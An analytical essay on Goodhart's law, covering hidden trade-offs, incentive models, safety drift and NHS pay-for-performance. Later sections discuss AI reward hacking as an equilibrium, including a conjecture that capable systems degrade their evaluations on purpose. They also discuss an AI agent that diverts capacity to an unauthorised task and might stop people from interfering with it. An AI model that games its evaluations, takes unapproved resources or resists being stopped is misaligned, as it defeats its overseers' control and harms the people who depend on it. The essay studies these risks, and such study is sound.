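In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth tried to build a simple system in which optimising an almost-right measure does worse than not optimising at all, and found it surprisingly hard. Random noise of roughly constant size is not enough, because optimising the measure harder still improves the real goal on average, as it did for the coach who picked players by height.

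For pursuing a proxy to end worse than doing nothing, something has to make the error grow as the proxy rises. In the general form used in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the goal equals the proxy plus a discrepancy. On the platform, the discrepancy is c + d, and it shrinks because the attention that sustained it has gone to a + b.

Wentworth draws a causal diagram of his nail factory to find the source of the error. The number of nails would be a safe target if the factory's inputs affected the nails' economic value only through that number, but the shape of the mould also affects value through the nails' size.

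Even then, a factory that began with a random mould would probably see no harm at first. The mould could just as easily be too big as too small, and shrinking one that made giant, useless nails would produce more nails of a more useful size. Wentworth concludes that harm requires a starting point that people have already improved, which he thinks most real systems have. He adds that even from a Pareto-optimal start, the total may improve for a while. For example, a factory with a needlessly perfectionist culture might benefit from making more nails of lower quality.

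Whether a start is Pareto-optimal does not determine whether it satisfies Actual Balance. A platform devoted entirely to diversity would start at (0, 0, 10, 0), with no slack and a U of only 10, and pursuing revenue and engagement would raise U to 14.1. The platform that began at (2, 2, 6, 6) had slack but ended in a loss. Still, the easy improvements that Wentworth describes make Actual Balance more likely, because they raise the starting U. If the people at (2, 2) in Neth's example had first used their slack to raise both goods equally, they would have reached about (3.32, 3.32), with a U of 6.64. Pursuing x to the end would then have lowered U by 2.4 instead of raising it by 0.25.

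In the comments on *All I know is Goodhart*, Isnasene gave a broader reason why the strong claim depends on an unusually good start. Isnasene argued that hard optimisation changes the world until the proxy no longer tracks anything valuable. Pursuing the proxy is then like acting at random, which tends to undo what people have built up.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI system with the value that a highly capable system would reach by pursuing an arbitrary goal. A robot running on random, untrained settings would fall over and do little harm, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might make the world unrecognisable. They prove that if most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing and the present is worth a good deal, a fully optimised proxy falls short of a safety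 threshold unless it contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. With limited optimisation, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the present.

Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. This assumption fits a nearly arbitrary goal better than it fits the platform's proxy, which gets two of the four goods exactly right. They also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the information required would probably still be enormous.

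When goods compete, pursuing a proxy causes a loss if the start is better than the best state that remains possible without the omitted goods. That depends on which goods the proxy leaves out, so an above-average start is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss. The average U over all the platform's feasible states, with no good below zero, is about 13.6. Measuring three of the four goods raises U to 17.3 from an above-average start of 16. A start at (3, 3, 3, 3) is below average, with a U of 12, and measuring revenue alone still lowers U to 10.

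## Why does past experience hide the loss?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and Neth's balance conditions apply once someone has chosen a proxy, but they don't explain why sensible people would choose one that omits something valuable. Past experience can lead people to make this choice in two ways. If the omitted good has never varied, their records contain no information about its worth. If it has varied, it may have risen and fallen with the measured good, so the two seem to support each other even though they compete for the same resource.

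### A good that never changed

Suppose the runner keeps a weekly diary of hours spent running, hours spent with friends and a reliable score for how good the week was. In weeks with 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours of running, the scores are 21, 22, 23 and 24, and the time with friends is always 10 hours. The scores fit the line U = 20 + x exactly, where U is the score and x is hours of running, so the proxy passes any check the runner can make against the diary.

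The diary doesn't show how much of the 20 comes from time with friends. Let w be the worth of an hour with friends and c the contribution of everything else in the runner's life, so that U = c + x + wy. Since y has always been 10, the diary implies only that c + 10w = 20, which many pairs of c and w satisfy.

| Worth of an hour with friends (w) | Everything else (c) | U at x = 2, y = 10 | U at x = 10, y = 10 | U at x = 20, y = 0 |
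|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | −10 | 22 | 30 | 10 |

The true values are w = 2 and c = 0, but all four pairs fit every past week perfectly. They also give the same forecast for any untried week in which time with friends stays at 10 hours. A cautious runner might add one hour at a time and compare each new score with the forecast. The forecast would be exactly right at every step from 5 to 10 hours of running, so the runner would have the most evidence for the proxy just before it failed.

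Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when different values of it would produce the same data. This problem is worse than imprecision, which shrinks as data accumulate. A thousand more weeks of spending 10 hours with friends would leave w as uncertain as four weeks do.

Least squares, the usual method for estimating such weights, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. *Use and Abuse of Regression* (Box, 1966) restates Gauss's result that if each observation is a weighted sum of known quantities plus a random error, and the errors average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated, least squares gives unbiased estimates with the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimates. This guarantee doesn't help with the runner's diary, because the column of tens is a multiple of the column of ones that represents the constant c. Infinitely many pairs of w and c therefore minimize the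 squared errors equally well, and no linear unbiased estimate of w exists.

The worth of a good that varies only slightly is almost as difficult to estimate. Suppose the weekly scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and time with friends varies by a standard deviation of six minutes (0.1 hours), independently of running. After n weeks, the standard error of the estimated w is roughly 1/(0.1√n). After a year it is about 1.4, so you could not reliably distinguish a true worth of 2 from zero. Bringing the standard error down to 0.5 would take 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. If time with friends varied by an hour, the standard error after one year would be about 0.14.

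Someone reading the diary could easily confuse what explains changes in U with what makes up U. Running explains all the variation in the runner's scores but supplies 2 of the 22 points in a typical week. The other 20 come from friends and account for none of the variation.

### The same problem in the study of disease

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this argument about the causes of disease in his 1985 paper "Sick individuals and sick populations". Marmot's commentary on that paper, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, explains the simplest form of the argument in terms of the range of exposure. If everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, researchers would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer, because it would not explain why some people fell ill and others didn't. They would find only whatever else distinguished the sick from the well. Rose thought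 they would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

Rose also gave a real example, the possible effect of soft water on deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Everyone in Scotland drank soft water, and comparisons between Scottish districts showed no relation between the water and the death rate. A relation appeared only when researchers looked at the whole United Kingdom, where the water varied much more. The runner's case has the same statistical difficulty, except that time with friends is the same across weeks, whereas the exposure in Rose's examples is the same across people.

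Explained variation can be a poor guide to a cause's importance even when exposure to it does vary. Marmot reports that age, smoking and employment level together accounted for only 7% of the individual variance in lung cancer mortality among British civil servants in the first Whitehall study. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Most smokers did not die of lung cancer, so knowing that someone smoked did little to predict whether they would die of it.

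Rose's remedy was to compare a uniform population with other populations, or with itself at other times. The runner could similarly compare experiences with people who see less of their friends. Comparisons between populations can mislead, because even if a country with more smokers has more lung cancer, the smokers may not be the ones who get it. Epidemiologists call this the ecological fallacy. The runner's comparison could mislead too, since people who see little of their friends may differ from the runner in health, work or temperament, and may care less about company. Still, a doubtful comparison is more useful than a diary that contains no information about the question.

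This argument has limits, because records are not the only evidence about what matters. The runner can imagine a month without friends, or remember a lonely year at school, and guess that it would be bad. An organisation that decides by its figures is more likely to miss the loss, because its managers must weigh a hunch about something that has never changed against a measure that has predicted every result so far. Until the omitted good changes, the records cannot show whether it matters, so varying it deliberately can serve as a test. Inverse reward design, a method for automated systems, instead treats a stated objective as reliable only in the situations its designer had in mind.

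### Rivals that rise together

A second runner has a varying amount of free time and spends all of it on running and friends. The true goal is still U = x + 2y. This runner has four equally common kinds of week.

| Free hours | Share spent running | x (running) | y (friends) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 9 | 6 | 21 |

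Among weeks with the same number of free hours, those with more running have a lower U. But across all four kinds of week, the two with the most running have higher scores, 24 and 21, against 14.4 and 12.6 for the others. A straight line fitted to U and running alone would rise by 1.38 points per hour of running, even though replacing an hour with friends by an hour of running lowers U by 1 point. The slope overstates even what running is worth by itself, because it includes the effect of the extra time with friends in weeks with more free hours.

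The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong described this effect in 1986. They wanted to explain why animals that invest more in one costly activity often invest more in others too, although all of them draw on the same food and energy. Their model separates how much of a resource an individual acquires from how the individual divides it. Let A be the total and B the share that goes to the first good. The two goods are then

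x = AB and y = A(1 − B).

Their covariance is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. By definition it is

cov(x, y) = E[A²B(1 − B)] − E[AB] × E[A(1 − B)],

where E means the average. Suppose that A and B vary independently, and let a be the mean of A and m the mean of B. Independence allows each average to split into a part for A and a part for B:

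cov(x, y) = E[A²] × E[B(1 − B)] − a²m(1 − m).

The average of A² is var A + a², and the average of B(1 − B) is m(1 − m) − var B. Substituting these and multiplying out cancels the terms in a²m(1 − m) and leaves

cov(x, y) = var A × m(1 − m) − var B × (var A + a²).

The first term comes from variation in the total, which moves both goods in the same direction. The second comes from variation in the split, which moves them in opposite directions. The second runner has a mean total of 12 hours with a standard deviation of 3, and a mean share of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The covariance is therefore

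9 × 0.25 − 0.01 × (9 + 144) = 2.25 − 1.53 = +0.72.

If every week had exactly 12 free hours, the first term would be zero and the covariance would be −0.01 × 144 = −1.44. The correlation would fall from 0.19 to −1, even though the runner divided time the same way. With this much variation in the share, the correlation changes sign when the standard deviation of total free hours is about 2.45 hours.

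Someone who sets out to run more changes the share, B. Their past experience mostly reflects changes in the total, A, so it is a bad guide to what will happen next. In the past, an extra hour of running came with about 11 more minutes with friends, on average, but when the total is fixed, it comes with 60 fewer minutes with them.

The formula holds only if the share is independent of the total. That isn't true for Isnasene's runner, who spent all the extra time in busier weeks on running, so the column of tens returns.

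Better records would help the second runner much more than Isnasene's runner, because the second runner's loss stays hidden only if they look at nothing but running. Both goods vary, and they aren't perfectly correlated, so a diary that recorded both would yield the correct weights of 1 and 2. Even a record of total free hours would reveal the conflict, because the runner could then compare weeks with the same number of free hours.

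### What birds show about hidden trade-offs

Biologists have tested this idea on birds. A parent that raises more chicks should have less energy left for its own survival, but parents also differ in health and in how much food they can find. Researchers can observe how well birds with naturally large clutches survive, or add chicks to a nest and see how well the parents survive. If differences between parents hide the trade-off, the two methods should give opposite results.

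*No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combined 58 experimental and 20 observational estimates of how birds' survival varies with clutch size. Birds that naturally laid more eggs survived better, while birds given extra chicks survived worse. With clutch size expressed as a proportional increase, the estimated effect on the log odds of survival was +0.39 in the observational studies (95% interval 0.06 to 0.71) and −0.27 in the experiments (−0.50 to −0.04). Both effects differed from zero, though the intervals were wide. Measured per egg, neither effect was distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them was still clear.

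This is good evidence that observation alone can give a trade-off the wrong sign, but weaker evidence that plentiful food is the reason. Winder and colleagues attribute the positive association to individual quality, which includes a bird's condition and genes as well as its surroundings. They also mention that birds may lay fewer eggs in the year before they die, which could link small clutches with poor survival even among birds that found the same amount of food.

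The loss these differences hid was also small. When Winder and colleagues projected its effect over a bird's lifetime, they found it too weak to limit clutch size within a species. It became substantial only when experimenters made birds raise more young than they naturally would. Anyone pursuing a proxy therefore has a separate reason to distrust past experience, because it may cover only the range of behaviour where the trade-off is weak, and hard optimisation goes outside that range.

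*Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with birds that breed more than once a year. Several studies found that parents who put more care into their first brood were no less likely to attempt a second. But parents in better circumstances may do more of both, which would hide the trade-off between them. When researchers gave eastern bluebirds extra food during the first brood, more females attempted a second, which suggests that a shortage of energy had been limiting them. Experiments can mislead too, since adding chicks to a nest may change how parents perceive the danger from predators as well as their workload.

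### Why the fall itself may go unseen

Once running replaces time with friends, Isnasene's runner can see from the diary that something is wrong. At 14 hours of running, the old line predicts a score of 34 for the week, but the actual score is 26.

Working out the cause is harder, because running and time with friends now change together. If the diary had a column for time with friends, the runner could calculate both weights by combining the new weeks with the old ones, in which only running varied. Without that column, exhaustion from running more than 10 hours could explain the scores just as well.

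The wrong explanation can make the right remedy look like a failure. Suppose the runner is spending 14 hours running and 6 with friends, so U is 26, and then cuts back to 10 hours of running. If the 4 hours saved go to nothing in particular, U drops to 22. The runner is back to the amount of running that once gave a score of 30, but feels worse than before the cut, and would naturally conclude that cutting back was a mistake.

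### When the outcome stays good while the margin shrinks

The runner feels the loss at once, but a loss of safety may not be felt at once because most of safety's value lies in preventing rare events. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organisation can use up its margin of safety without anyone deciding to.

Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first means economic failure, crossing the second means an unacceptable workload, and crossing the third, the limit of functionally acceptable performance, may cause an accident. Inside these boundaries, people have much freedom and vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas. They find ways of working that take less effort, while managers push them towards ways that cost less. Both pressures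 move the work away from the first two boundaries and steadily towards the third.

As in the runner example, some goods are measured and another is omitted. Here, output and economy are measured and the safety margin is omitted. The margin competes with them for the same time, money and staff, so it can shrink even if nobody wants less safety.

The drift can go unnoticed because well-designed systems have several layers of protection and, as Rasmussen explains, breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect. Suppose a plant faces 50 dangerous situations a year and has four independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. An accident happens only if all four fail, so the plant has a 95% chance of going ten years without one. If it drops a safeguard to save money, an accident becomes ten times as likely in each dangerous situation, but the chance of an accident-free decade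 is still 61%. Most plants that did this would have lower costs and no accidents in those ten years. If they took that record as proof that the safeguard was unnecessary and dropped another, their chance of a further ten years without an accident would be less than 1%.

Real safeguards are unlikely to be independent, because the same pressure to save money weakens all of them. How much one person can safely cut also depends on what others have already cut. In Rasmussen's example, the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and schedules had each tried to reduce costs in their own area, and none of them could easily see the combined effect.

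Rasmussen also cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as evidence that such accidents follow a systematic drift rather than a coincidence of separate errors. Those cases support the mechanism, but they can't show how often drift ends in disaster, because they don't include organisations that drifted just as far and then stopped or were lucky.

A plant's safety margin may have been shrinking for years without anyone noticing, because the results that people look at hardly change. The plant can therefore learn little about its margin from recent results and has to measure the margin itself. The runner's time with friends, by contrast, was constant for a long time, and when it fell, the weekly score fell immediately.

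Even a direct measurement can miss the drift if it is taken only once. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tried to make Rasmussen's idea measurable in software. When a request to a program fails, the software can retry it, which may succeed but also adds work. In two test runs, a group of requests had 100 first attempts and 20 retries, so retries made up 16.67% of the total, well under the limit of 50%. The current reading was the same in both runs, even though the share had just fallen to that level in one and had just risen towards the limit in the other.

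Krasnovsky also distinguished a change in the system from a change in the standard. Lowering the limit from 50% to 20% brought the second run much closer to the limit, although the software had not changed. These limits were administrative settings, and Krasnovsky has not established that crossing them makes the service fail. The distinction still matters for any omitted good that someone tracks, because people can misjudge a decline if their idea of an acceptable level moves with it.

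### When the idea of normal moves

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described such a movement in 1995 and called it a shifting baseline. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the size of the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later changes from there. By the time the next generation took over, the stocks had shrunk, and the new scientists took that smaller size as normal.

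A steady decline can become very large in this way without looking large to anyone. Suppose a stock shrinks by 1% a year and a scientist's career lasts 30 years. Each scientist sees the stock fall by about 26% from the level at the start of their career, which they regard as normal. After four successive careers, it has fallen by about 70%.

Shifting the baseline this way requires a change of observers, or at least very poor memory. Someone who spent 10 hours a week with friends for years and now spends 2 can remember the difference, even if they have never thought about what those hours were worth. Pauly's scientists may have tracked the stocks carefully, but they started the comparison too late. Isnasene's runner knows the starting level exactly but has no evidence of how much it matters.

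The two problems can occur one after the other in an organisation that outlasts its staff. Imagine an office where experienced employees have always spent about five hours a week helping newcomers. Nobody records this time, because it never changes. The office then begins to reward the number of cases closed, and over ten years the help shrinks to one hour. Employees who joined in the last few years consider one or two hours normal. If someone later suspects that newcomers used to get more help, they can't confirm it from the old files, because nobody recorded the original five hours.

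## Does the failure remain cooperative when people respond to incentives?

The runner chose a measure and pursued it alone, whereas the office that began to reward closed cases gave its staff a personal reason to let the help for newcomers shrink. Rewards like this make it harder to judge whether a setting is cooperative, and variations on the office example show why.

Suppose the office pays flat salaries and displays the number of closed cases on a screen. The staff all want to serve the public well, but the number is the only sign they have of how they are doing, so each of them spends a little less time on newcomers. If ten people each spend half an hour less per week, newcomers lose five hours. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim calls this accidental steering: several agents, possibly with the same goals, push a system into an extreme state through actions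 that are harmless on their own.

Now suppose the office pays a bonus for each closed case. The staff close more cases, all of them properly, and help newcomers less. Finally, suppose some staff start closing unfinished cases and reopening them under new numbers.

| Case | Do people share the true goal? | Is the measured result genuine? | Is the setting cooperative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person pursuing a proxy alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
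| A team that sees only the measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workers who follow rewards honestly | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
| Deliberate gaming | Partly or not at all | Often not | No |

### Why honest workers are hard to classify

Staff who move their hours towards work that earns a bonus don't want to defeat the measure or make newcomers struggle, so they fit the literal definition of a cooperative setting. But they also want the bonus itself, which the office values only as a means to good work. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category requires only such a mismatch of goals, and it includes cases where a regulator's own incentive produced the behaviour.

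Researchers who study public services disagree in a similar way. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examine targets in English health care and define gaming broadly enough to include doing worse wherever the targets don't apply. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, call this effort substitution and reserve "gaming" for making measured performance look better than it is.

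Bevan and Hood's definition fits poorly with their own account of motives. They say that gaming will not come from "honest triers", who broadly share the goals of the people in charge and don't manipulate data. But an honest trier whose week is already full has to take time from other work to meet a new target. If nobody measures that other work, the result counts as gaming under their definition, even though the person is not a gamer. Kelman and Friedman's division avoids this problem and suits competing goods better, because the loss depends on how people divide their time.

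What the workers know also matters. A clerk who doesn't know that newcomers depend on her help is in much the same position as the runner. If she does know, and expects her manager to object, she has accepted the harm for the sake of the bonus, even if she doesn't want it, and she meets the definition only narrowly. The figures will look the same in both cases. Bevan and Hood point out that a controller who sees only that a target has been met can't tell good service from neglect elsewhere, or even from invented data.

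### One supply of effort

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of how workers with several tasks respond to incentives. It doesn't require the workers to be dishonest. The paper's leading example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills that the tests measured.

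Suppose a worker has ten hours, spends m of them on measured work and n on unmeasured work, and produces results worth m + 2n to the employer. Under flat pay, the worker doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The employer asks for an even split, which is worth 5 + 10 = 15. The employer then offers a bonus on m alone. An hour of n now earns nothing extra, so the worker spends all ten hours on m, and the value falls to 10. Measured output has doubled, but the employer is worse off than under flat pay, as in Armstrong's strong claim. (The even split was not ideal either, since ten hours of n would have been worth 20.)

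In this example, even a tiny bonus would lead the worker to spend all ten hours on the rewarded work, because an hour takes the same effort wherever the worker spends it. A worker who cared about the neglected work would need a larger bonus to abandon it.

Holmström and Milgrom also cover tasks that compete less directly. Let C(m, n) be the personal cost to the worker of effort on the two tasks, and let B(m, n) be the benefit to the employer. If the worker does some of both tasks and the employer can't measure n at all, the best bonus per unit of m is

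α = (B_m − B_n × C_mn/C_nn) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C_mm − C_mn²/C_nn)).

B_m and B_n are the benefits of a little more of each task. The double subscripts mark second derivatives, which describe how the marginal cost of one task changes with effort on that task or the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. A larger r or σ² makes the denominator larger and the bonus smaller.

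Because the two tasks compete, the worker gives up C_mn/C_nn units of n for each extra unit of m. The numerator is therefore the employer's gain from the extra m minus the loss from the displaced n, and it plays the same role as a − bp/q did for the runner. With m + 2n, the numerator is 0.5 if an extra hour of m displaces a quarter of an hour of n, and zero if it displaces half an hour. If it displaces more, the formula calls for a penalty on measured work. Holmström and Milgrom note that if workers can lower their measured output without effort, the best incentive may be none.

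Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. If learning basic skills makes harder thinking easier to teach, the two are complements, and the case for a bonus is stronger. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in the same principal-agent tradition, in which one party uses imperfect proxies to design rewards for another.

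### When flat pay is best

Holmström and Milgrom prove that flat pay can be best even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that a job with none of these unmeasured qualities is worth nothing, however punctual. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all the contractor's effort to punctuality, and any penalty for finishing on time drives all of it away from punctuality. Under flat pay, the contractor is willing to divide that effort as the homeowner asks.

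The ten-hour example doesn't satisfy the assumption about worthless jobs, since ten hours of m are still worth 10. Flat pay does better in that example because the worker puts in ten hours with or without a bonus. If the bonus raised the total to 16 hours, all on m, the value would be 16 instead of 15, before subtracting the cost of the extra effort. If flat pay produced only four hours, split evenly and worth 6, the bonus would look much better. Holmström and Milgrom therefore assume that people will do some work without any bonus, perhaps because they enjoy it. That is plausible for many teachers but less so for people doing dull work unsupervised.

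The bonus is enough to explain the worker's behaviour, so nobody in this model has to be as ignorant of what n is worth as the runner was. Ignorance may still explain why the employer offers the bonus. An employer who knows the value of n has a reason to withhold it, but one who has always seen five hours of n may never have learned what those hours are worth, and may offer the bonus in good faith.

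Rewards don't always have this effect. Kelman and Friedman studied a target to treat every patient in English emergency departments within four hours. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects others had predicted. The hospitals may have had slack, or shorter waits may have made other work easier. Either would fit the multitask model, but we can't tell from the lack of side effects which was true.

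### How honest effort can turn into gaming

Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, treats manipulation as a separate variant of the model. In this variant, the worker can raise the measure through useful work or through a second activity that has no value, and the same bonus rewards both.

Holmström's main example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers. These sales had been genuine and highly profitable. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. Holmström also describes cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 Atlanta schools, but he considers teaching to the test a bigger issue than cheating in the debate over test-based rewards.

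Bevan and Hood suggest that targets can change the people subject to them, as honest staff learn how not gaming puts them at a disadvantage and gradually begin to game. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) simulates a related process among competitors who care about the true goal and know more about it than the proxy captures. Those who score badly on the proxy risk being replaced by newcomers who inherit the winners' practices, so practices that favour the proxy can spread even if nobody's values change. In the simulation, the drift usually stops at a level that depends on how much information the proxy contains and how strongly people want to do their jobs well.

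### The same model applied to AI evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the multitask model over to AI systems. The worker becomes an AI system, and the pay becomes the score that its training rewards. They start from five assumptions:

1. The quality of the system's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
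3. The system's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Its effort is limited.
5. Each tool the system can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

For their main theorem, Wang and Huang use the first four and also assume that the system acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the quality dimensions. Let w be the true worth of a dimension, r the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The system gives a measured dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. Dividing this weight by w gives the distortion index, which is lowest for the unmeasured dimensions.

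By the theorem, an unmeasured dimension never gets more effort than it would under the best allocation, and it gets strictly less if both allocations give every dimension some effort. The proof uses the limit on total effort. If the dimension with the lowest index got more effort than in the best allocation, every other dimension would have to as well, and the total would exceed the limit.

Suppose a system has 12 units of effort to divide among three equally valuable dimensions, the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5.

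| Dimension | Evaluation weight (r) | Distortion index | Best effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Candour about doubt | Not measured | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

The true value falls from 6 to about 5.3, and candour falls most, as the theorem predicts. Wang and Huang also claim that a measured dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort, but accuracy has an index of 1.1 and gets too little, because effort has shifted from it to satisfaction. They also claim that a dimension with a higher index gets more effort than one with a lower index, but this can be false when the dimensions differ in true worth. The index is better for comparing dimensions than for forecasting each one.

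Wang and Huang also state that some true value is always lost, but there may be no loss if the best allocation already puts no effort into the unmeasured dimensions, as when the runner's watch counted time with friends. Where there is a loss, they measure it against the best possible allocation, so it is an ideal loss in Neth's sense. The theorem doesn't show that anyone ends up worse off than before the evaluation began.

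Wang and Huang's result about tools has a larger gap. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that adds five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The fifth assumption does imply that coverage falls, but it doesn't imply their further conclusion that the distortion grows without bound. If nothing were measured, the system in their model would weigh every dimension correctly and behave ideally. In a version of the example where the evaluation covers only satisfaction, the system achieves 86% of the best possible value with two dimensions and 99.6% with 1,000.

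This strange result comes from the assumption that, apart from the effect of the evaluation, the system weights every dimension in exactly the proportions its designers would want. A system that had learned what to value only from its evaluations would have no such weights, and it could neglect the unmeasured dimensions entirely. Wang and Huang propose ways to test their predictions but report no experiments.

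They also distinguish a system that shifts effort within a fixed evaluation from one that makes the evaluation itself less accurate. This resembles the difference between honest workers and gamers, except that a more capable system may produce work that is harder to check without intending to mislead. They conjecture, but do not prove, that systems begin to degrade their evaluations deliberately above some level of capability.

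### An agent that takes resources for its own goal

In the comments on *All I know is Goodhart*, Turner objected that mistaken proxies like the runner's are not the serious danger from AI. Someone who wants to be happy might take up dancing as a proxy and waste time they could have used better, but they can change course. An AI agent that maximises a proxy has a reason to stop people from interfering. Turner thought how proxies interact was worth considering, but far from the main reason Goodhart's law matters so much for AI safety.

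Isnasene admitted overlooking part of this and replied that both problems come from competition for resources. Maximising one thing reduces everything else that depends on the same resources, whether those are the hours in one person's week or the wealth of a whole society. Isnasene also qualified the earlier claim that harm depends on an unusually good start, since an AI agent would take resources even from people who had unusually few.

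*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a mild version of such an agent. The agent divides a fixed capacity between useful work for a firm and an unauthorised task, and it values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the task. It diverts capacity until the profit lost with the next unit equals the gain in its score. Suppose it has 10 units, values each unit of useful work at 1, and gets 3 ln(1 + b) from spending b units on the task. It then diverts 2 units, because the marginal gain from the task, 3/(1 + b), equals 1 when b = 2. A worker dividing time between two jobs makes the same calculation, but a worker who follows a bonus is doing what the employer chose to reward. The agent's owner never approved the task, so the setting is hard to call cooperative.

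Isnasene is right that the same arithmetic applies to an agent. If x is what the agent wants and y is everything people need from the same supply, the agent can use up what is spare and then start taking from y. Turner answered that the rivalry holds between agents with different goals. An agent that had gathered plenty of resources might be able to use them for people's benefit and still not do so. People can therefore lose by the agent's success because resources are scarce, but the agent would keep what it took because of its goal. The runner can stop after noticing the loss, and a weekly dinner with friends can limit it. A sufficiently powerful agent might prevent people from stopping it and remove whatever had protected them.

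## Where has this happened among people acting in good faith?

British family doctors, dairy breeders, wheat breeders and a software company have all pursued a number that left out something of value, and none of them had to cheat to raise it. Gaming is hardly possible in the two breeding cases, because cows and wheat plants cannot respond strategically to a target. The cases differ in how well they meet Isnasene's three conditions, which are a shared resource, an omitted good worth more than the measured one, and a long history in which the omitted good never changed.

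### Family doctors and the care outside the targets

In April 2004 the National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to 25% of general practitioners' income to published targets. The 76 clinical targets included the share of patients with diabetes who had a recent blood pressure reading. Another 70 covered the organisation of care and patients' experience. The framework covered a wide range of activities partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few.

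In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (BMJ, 2011), Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues tested whether doctors neglected care that earned them no incentive payments. They began with 428 indicators of good care and discarded any whose evidence base, coding or data availability had changed substantially during the study. That left 42, of which the incentive scheme rewarded 23. For each indicator, they projected the trend from 2000-1 to 2002-3 forward and compared the projection with the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices.

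In the scheme's first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded indicators rose above their projections, while the unrewarded ones as a group stayed on trend. By the third year, unrewarded measurements, such as checking cholesterol in patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6% below projection overall. Seven of the nine unrewarded measurement indicators fell significantly below projection, as did four of the ten unrewarded prescribing indicators.

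Practices recorded cholesterol for 16.3% of patients with peripheral arterial disease in 2000-1 and for 53.7% in 2006-7. The projection for 2006-7 without the scheme was 63.8%. Patients were much better served than at the start, but perhaps worse served than if the scheme had never existed. Armstrong's inequality concerns the second comparison.

The result therefore depends on whether the old trend would have continued. Rapidly rising rates tend to level off as they approach 100%, and improvement slowed for some rewarded care too. Practices earned money for recording cholesterol in patients with coronary heart disease, yet the recording rate reached 89.1%, below the projected 93.2%. By the third year, six of the 23 rewarded indicators were significantly below projection. Neglect can't easily explain those shortfalls, although most practices had already passed the threshold for the maximum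 payment and had no financial reason to improve further.

Doran and colleagues had no untreated practices for comparison because the scheme began everywhere at once. They checked their method by predicting 2002-3 from the two years before it, and the errors were small. This makes a sudden change before the scheme unlikely, but it can't show what would have happened four years later without the scheme. In a reply to critics, *sad fact widely known* (2011), they agreed that a trial would have been better but defended the analysis of trends as the best design available without a control group.

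*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a recent review by Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), is not independent support for the finding about unrewarded care. It reports that 19 never-rewarded indicators were a median of 1.9 percentage points below trend after three years. All 19 come from a single paper, and they divide into nine simple processes and ten treatments, as Doran's unrewarded indicators do.

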